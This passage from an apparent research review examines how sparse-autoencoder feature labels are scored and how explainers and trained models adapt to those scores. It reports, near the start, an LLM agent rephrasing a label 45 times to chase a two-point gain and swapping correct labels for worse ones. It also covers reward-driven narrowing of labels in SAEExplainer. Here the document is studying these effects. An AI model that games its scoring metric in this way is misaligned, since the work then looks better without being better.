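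These strengths did not raise its scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's because the scorer rewarded that style. The agent seldom used its steering tool, since knowing how a feature affects output doesn't help with detection or fuzzing. On the feature with the nonstandard grammatical words, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times trying to gain two points. In several runs, it found a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one.

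The agent's and Delphi's scores correlated at 0.81, which Parkhamchuk and Payne take as a sign that the two styles converged. This is weak evidence, because some features are easier to label than others, which alone would make the scores correlate. Their account of how the labels changed between versions is more convincing.

A simple script beat both methods by trying several labelling strategies and keeping whichever label scored highest. Some of its advantage may be luck. If four labels are equally good and their scores have independent random errors of 2.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.6 points too high on average, slightly more than the 2.2-point gap between Delphi and the agent. Scoring the chosen label again on new passages would remove this effect.

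The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so running it on every feature in this SAE would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000. Other agents may give better value. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes a system that tests competing hypotheses with targeted prompts and several metrics, and reports better labels than one-shot methods on Gemma 2 models. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* starts from the idea that some features only seem impossible to explain because earlier studies gave the explainer a single attempt. An agent judged on several metrics gains less by exploiting what one of them misses, unless they all miss the same thing.

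### When activations are spread over many words

Parkhamchuk and Payne also grouped the features by token concentration, the fraction of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The table gives the average of the three scores for each group, with the best label for each feature in the third column.

| Token concentration | Features | Best label | Human | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
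| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.2–0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The best score falls from 91.6% to 76.7% as activations spread over more tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that this reflects a ceiling set by the SAE, because many features have no clean description that fits in a sentence. They also write that all three methods converge near the ceiling on difficult features, but the human labels are 17 points below it in the last row. Most groups have only five features, so the exact figures mean little.

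The high scores at the top of the table don't guarantee accurate labels either. The "stop" feature is active only on the word "stop", so its concentration is 1, and even its broad label scores almost perfectly. It is easy to write a high-scoring label for a concentrated feature, because naming its main token is usually enough to separate activating passages from random ones.

This shortcut doesn't work for features spread over common words. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe two labels as similarly broad, one for "month names in temporal contexts" and one for "function words in narrative text". The month label scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing, while the function-word label scored 39% and 68%. They attribute the difference to the features, but the labels also cover very different amounts of text. Few random passages mention a month, while almost all contain function words. Detection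 therefore penalises the function-word label for its breadth, but the month label could be much too broad without lowering its detection score.

### Longer labels

Listing every trigger avoids the tradeoff between broad and narrow labels, but it makes the label long. For one feature, Delphi used 89 words to list markers for days of the week and time ranges. Parkhamchuk and Payne preferred a 14-word version, which they summarise as "temporal information in formal event announcements". The shorter label is easier to read, but it might match announcements on which the feature is inactive.

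None of the three scores in their comparison takes length into account. Suppose a feature has many triggers, with the commonest causing half of its activations, the next a quarter, and so on. A label that lists the $k$ commonest triggers, with no false matches, gets a detection score of

$$1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,k+1}}.$$

One trigger gives a score of 0.75, two give 0.875 and four give 0.97. Each new trigger adds half as much as the last one but takes up about as much space in the label. Because every addition still raises the score, an explainer that tries to maximise it would keep adding triggers.

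Deducting points for each trigger a label lists would limit its length. With a deduction of 0.02 per trigger, the best label lists four and misses 6% of activations. With a deduction of 0.05, it lists three and misses 12.5%. Whoever sets the deduction therefore decides how narrow the labels will be. Someone searching a library of features might accept long lists, while someone reading hundreds of labels in a diagram would probably want short ones.

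Longer labels don't always score higher, as the "so far" example shows. The kind of detail added may matter more than the number of words. A list of separate triggers gives the scorer several simple things to look for, whereas a condition specifying which word counts, and in which phrase, is easier to misapply.

### Labels with a fixed structure

Ma and colleagues, who also developed the similar-sentence negatives, replace free prose with structured labels built from components, and refine them with an iterative, tree-based method. They report that both changes improved label quality. Separate components could also make errors easier to fix, since someone could add a missing trigger without rewriting the rest of the label.

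Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, go further and define a small formal language. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category of meaning. Labels can join these units in sequence, offer alternatives or restrict them to a context. In this language, the correct label for the "stop" feature is

`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol can't:])[:symbol stop:]`

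Removing the first part makes the label broad, and removing one of the alternatives makes it narrow. The format also determines whether "stopped" counts, since a symbol excludes it and a lexeme includes it. Fields and contexts are less exact. If a label is restricted to a "politics" context, the scorer must still decide what counts as politics.

Boggust and colleagues compared these labels with two kinds of prose label, using 100 features per layer from one SAE for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B. The structured labels had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for the prose labels. A statistical test ruled out a loss of more than 5% in clarity, a score that penalises broad labels, for all three SAEs, but ruled out the same loss in detection only for GPT-2. The shorter labels therefore lost little precision, though those for Gemma may have been somewhat worse at detection.

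The structured format also made labels more consistent. When the explainer labelled a feature from five different samples of its activating text, its structured labels were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two kinds of prose label. This consistency helps researchers find features that do the same job, although a consistent label can still be wrong. In the main comparison, the explainer worked from only the ten passages that most strongly activated each feature, so even its structured labels could miss triggers that don't appear in those passages.

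### Explainers filtered or trained against a score

Two systems from 2026 train a language model to label a feature from its direction in the SAE's decoder. The trained model doesn't need any activating text, so the errors it learns depend largely on how its developers choose the training labels.

*SAEVerbalizer* trains on labels from Neuronpedia that have passed a filter. The filter was needed because, in a manual check of 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, only 23 (11.5%) had both a coherent pattern in their strongest passages and an accurate label. A language model first judges each label against up to 12 of these passages, then applies a stricter test using eight. A label passes if the passages score at least 4 out of 5 for consistency and the label scores at least 4 for specificity and fits seven of the eight passages.

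This removes umbrella labels such as "things", but other broad labels can still pass. The judge sees only active passages, so it cannot detect that "the word *stop*" is missing a condition. If all eight passages contain "don't stop", the narrow label will also pass.

The filter is most likely to reject complete labels for features with several triggers. The judge is instructed to give a low score to a label that lists different meanings, even if every example matches something on the list. A label that covers buffers, "buff" and Buffy could fail, although it describes the feature better than "buffers" alone. The filter thus favours features with a single clear meaning and, where a feature has more than one, labels that mention only the main one. The trained model also writes at most 15 tokens, which leaves little room for a list.

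The system's main evaluation can't detect these errors. A judge compares each new label with the one from Neuronpedia and counts them as agreeing if one is a subset or superset of the other, so all three "stop" labels would count as agreeing with one another. The best model reached 56.1% agreement on 1,000 features that had passed the strictest filter. In one published example, the model's label looks too narrow. It wrote "lively atmosphere" for a feature whose strongest activations were always on "lively", including in descriptions of debates and music.

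*SAEExplainer* trains a model to label features, using each feature's activations as the reward. The model writes six candidate labels per feature, and another language model writes four short texts to fit each label. A label's reward is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces. Training then raises the probability of the best label relative to one whose reward is at least 15% lower, if such a label exists.

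Taking the highest activation means that a broad label needs only one successful text. If a share $p$ of the texts that fit a label activate the feature, the chance of at least one success in four is

$$1-(1-p)^4.$$

A label with a precision of 0.5 succeeds 94% of the time, so the reward barely penalises labels that are moderately too broad. "The word *stop*" is so broad that it succeeds only 19% of the time, if the generated sentences resemble the invented corpus. The narrow label always succeeds. The table compares the two labels under three objectives, assuming that the strongest passages all contain "don't stop".

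| Objective | "the word *stop*" (broad) | "*stop* after *don't*" (narrow) | Error it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with random inactive passages | 0.999 | 0.80 | too broad |
| *SAEVerbalizer*'s filter | probably passes | passes | too narrow, if there are several triggers |
| *SAEExplainer*'s reward | succeeds 19% of the time | always succeeds | too narrow |

*SAEExplainer* provides some direct evidence of this narrowing. Raising the number of candidate labels per feature from two to ten increased the share of generated texts that activated the feature, but made the labels worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. The paper attributes this to selecting for high activation, which "inherently narrows the semantic scope" of a label.

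The labels changed in the same direction. One began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly. After two rounds of training, the label was about shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and every text written from it activated the feature strongly. The first label was clearly too broad, but the test does not measure whether the feature also responds to other navies. Another label named so many details of the Dart programming language that a text written from it activated the feature at 135.5, compared with a recorded maximum of 80.6. A label that produces such extreme text may describe the feature's typical activations poorly.

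On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of the texts written from *SAEExplainer*'s labels activated the feature to at least half of its strongest recorded activation, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If "can't stop" activated the "stop" feature a fifth as strongly as "don't stop", the correct label would score 0.60 on this measure and the narrow one would score 1.

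A human test gives more independent support. For each of 50 features, three annotators read a label and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. They averaged about 43.7 correct choices out of 50 with *SAEExplainer*'s labels and 31 with Neuronpedia's, so people could evidently use the detailed labels. But the activating text was always a strong example, so the test didn't penalize labels that missed weaker ones.

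As with generation scoring, combining the reward with recall on natural passages from the whole activation range would remove the incentive to narrow labels. However, a scorer must apply each label to those passages to measure recall. If the scorer mishandles qualified labels, as it seems to have done with "so far", training would teach the explainer to leave out the qualifications.
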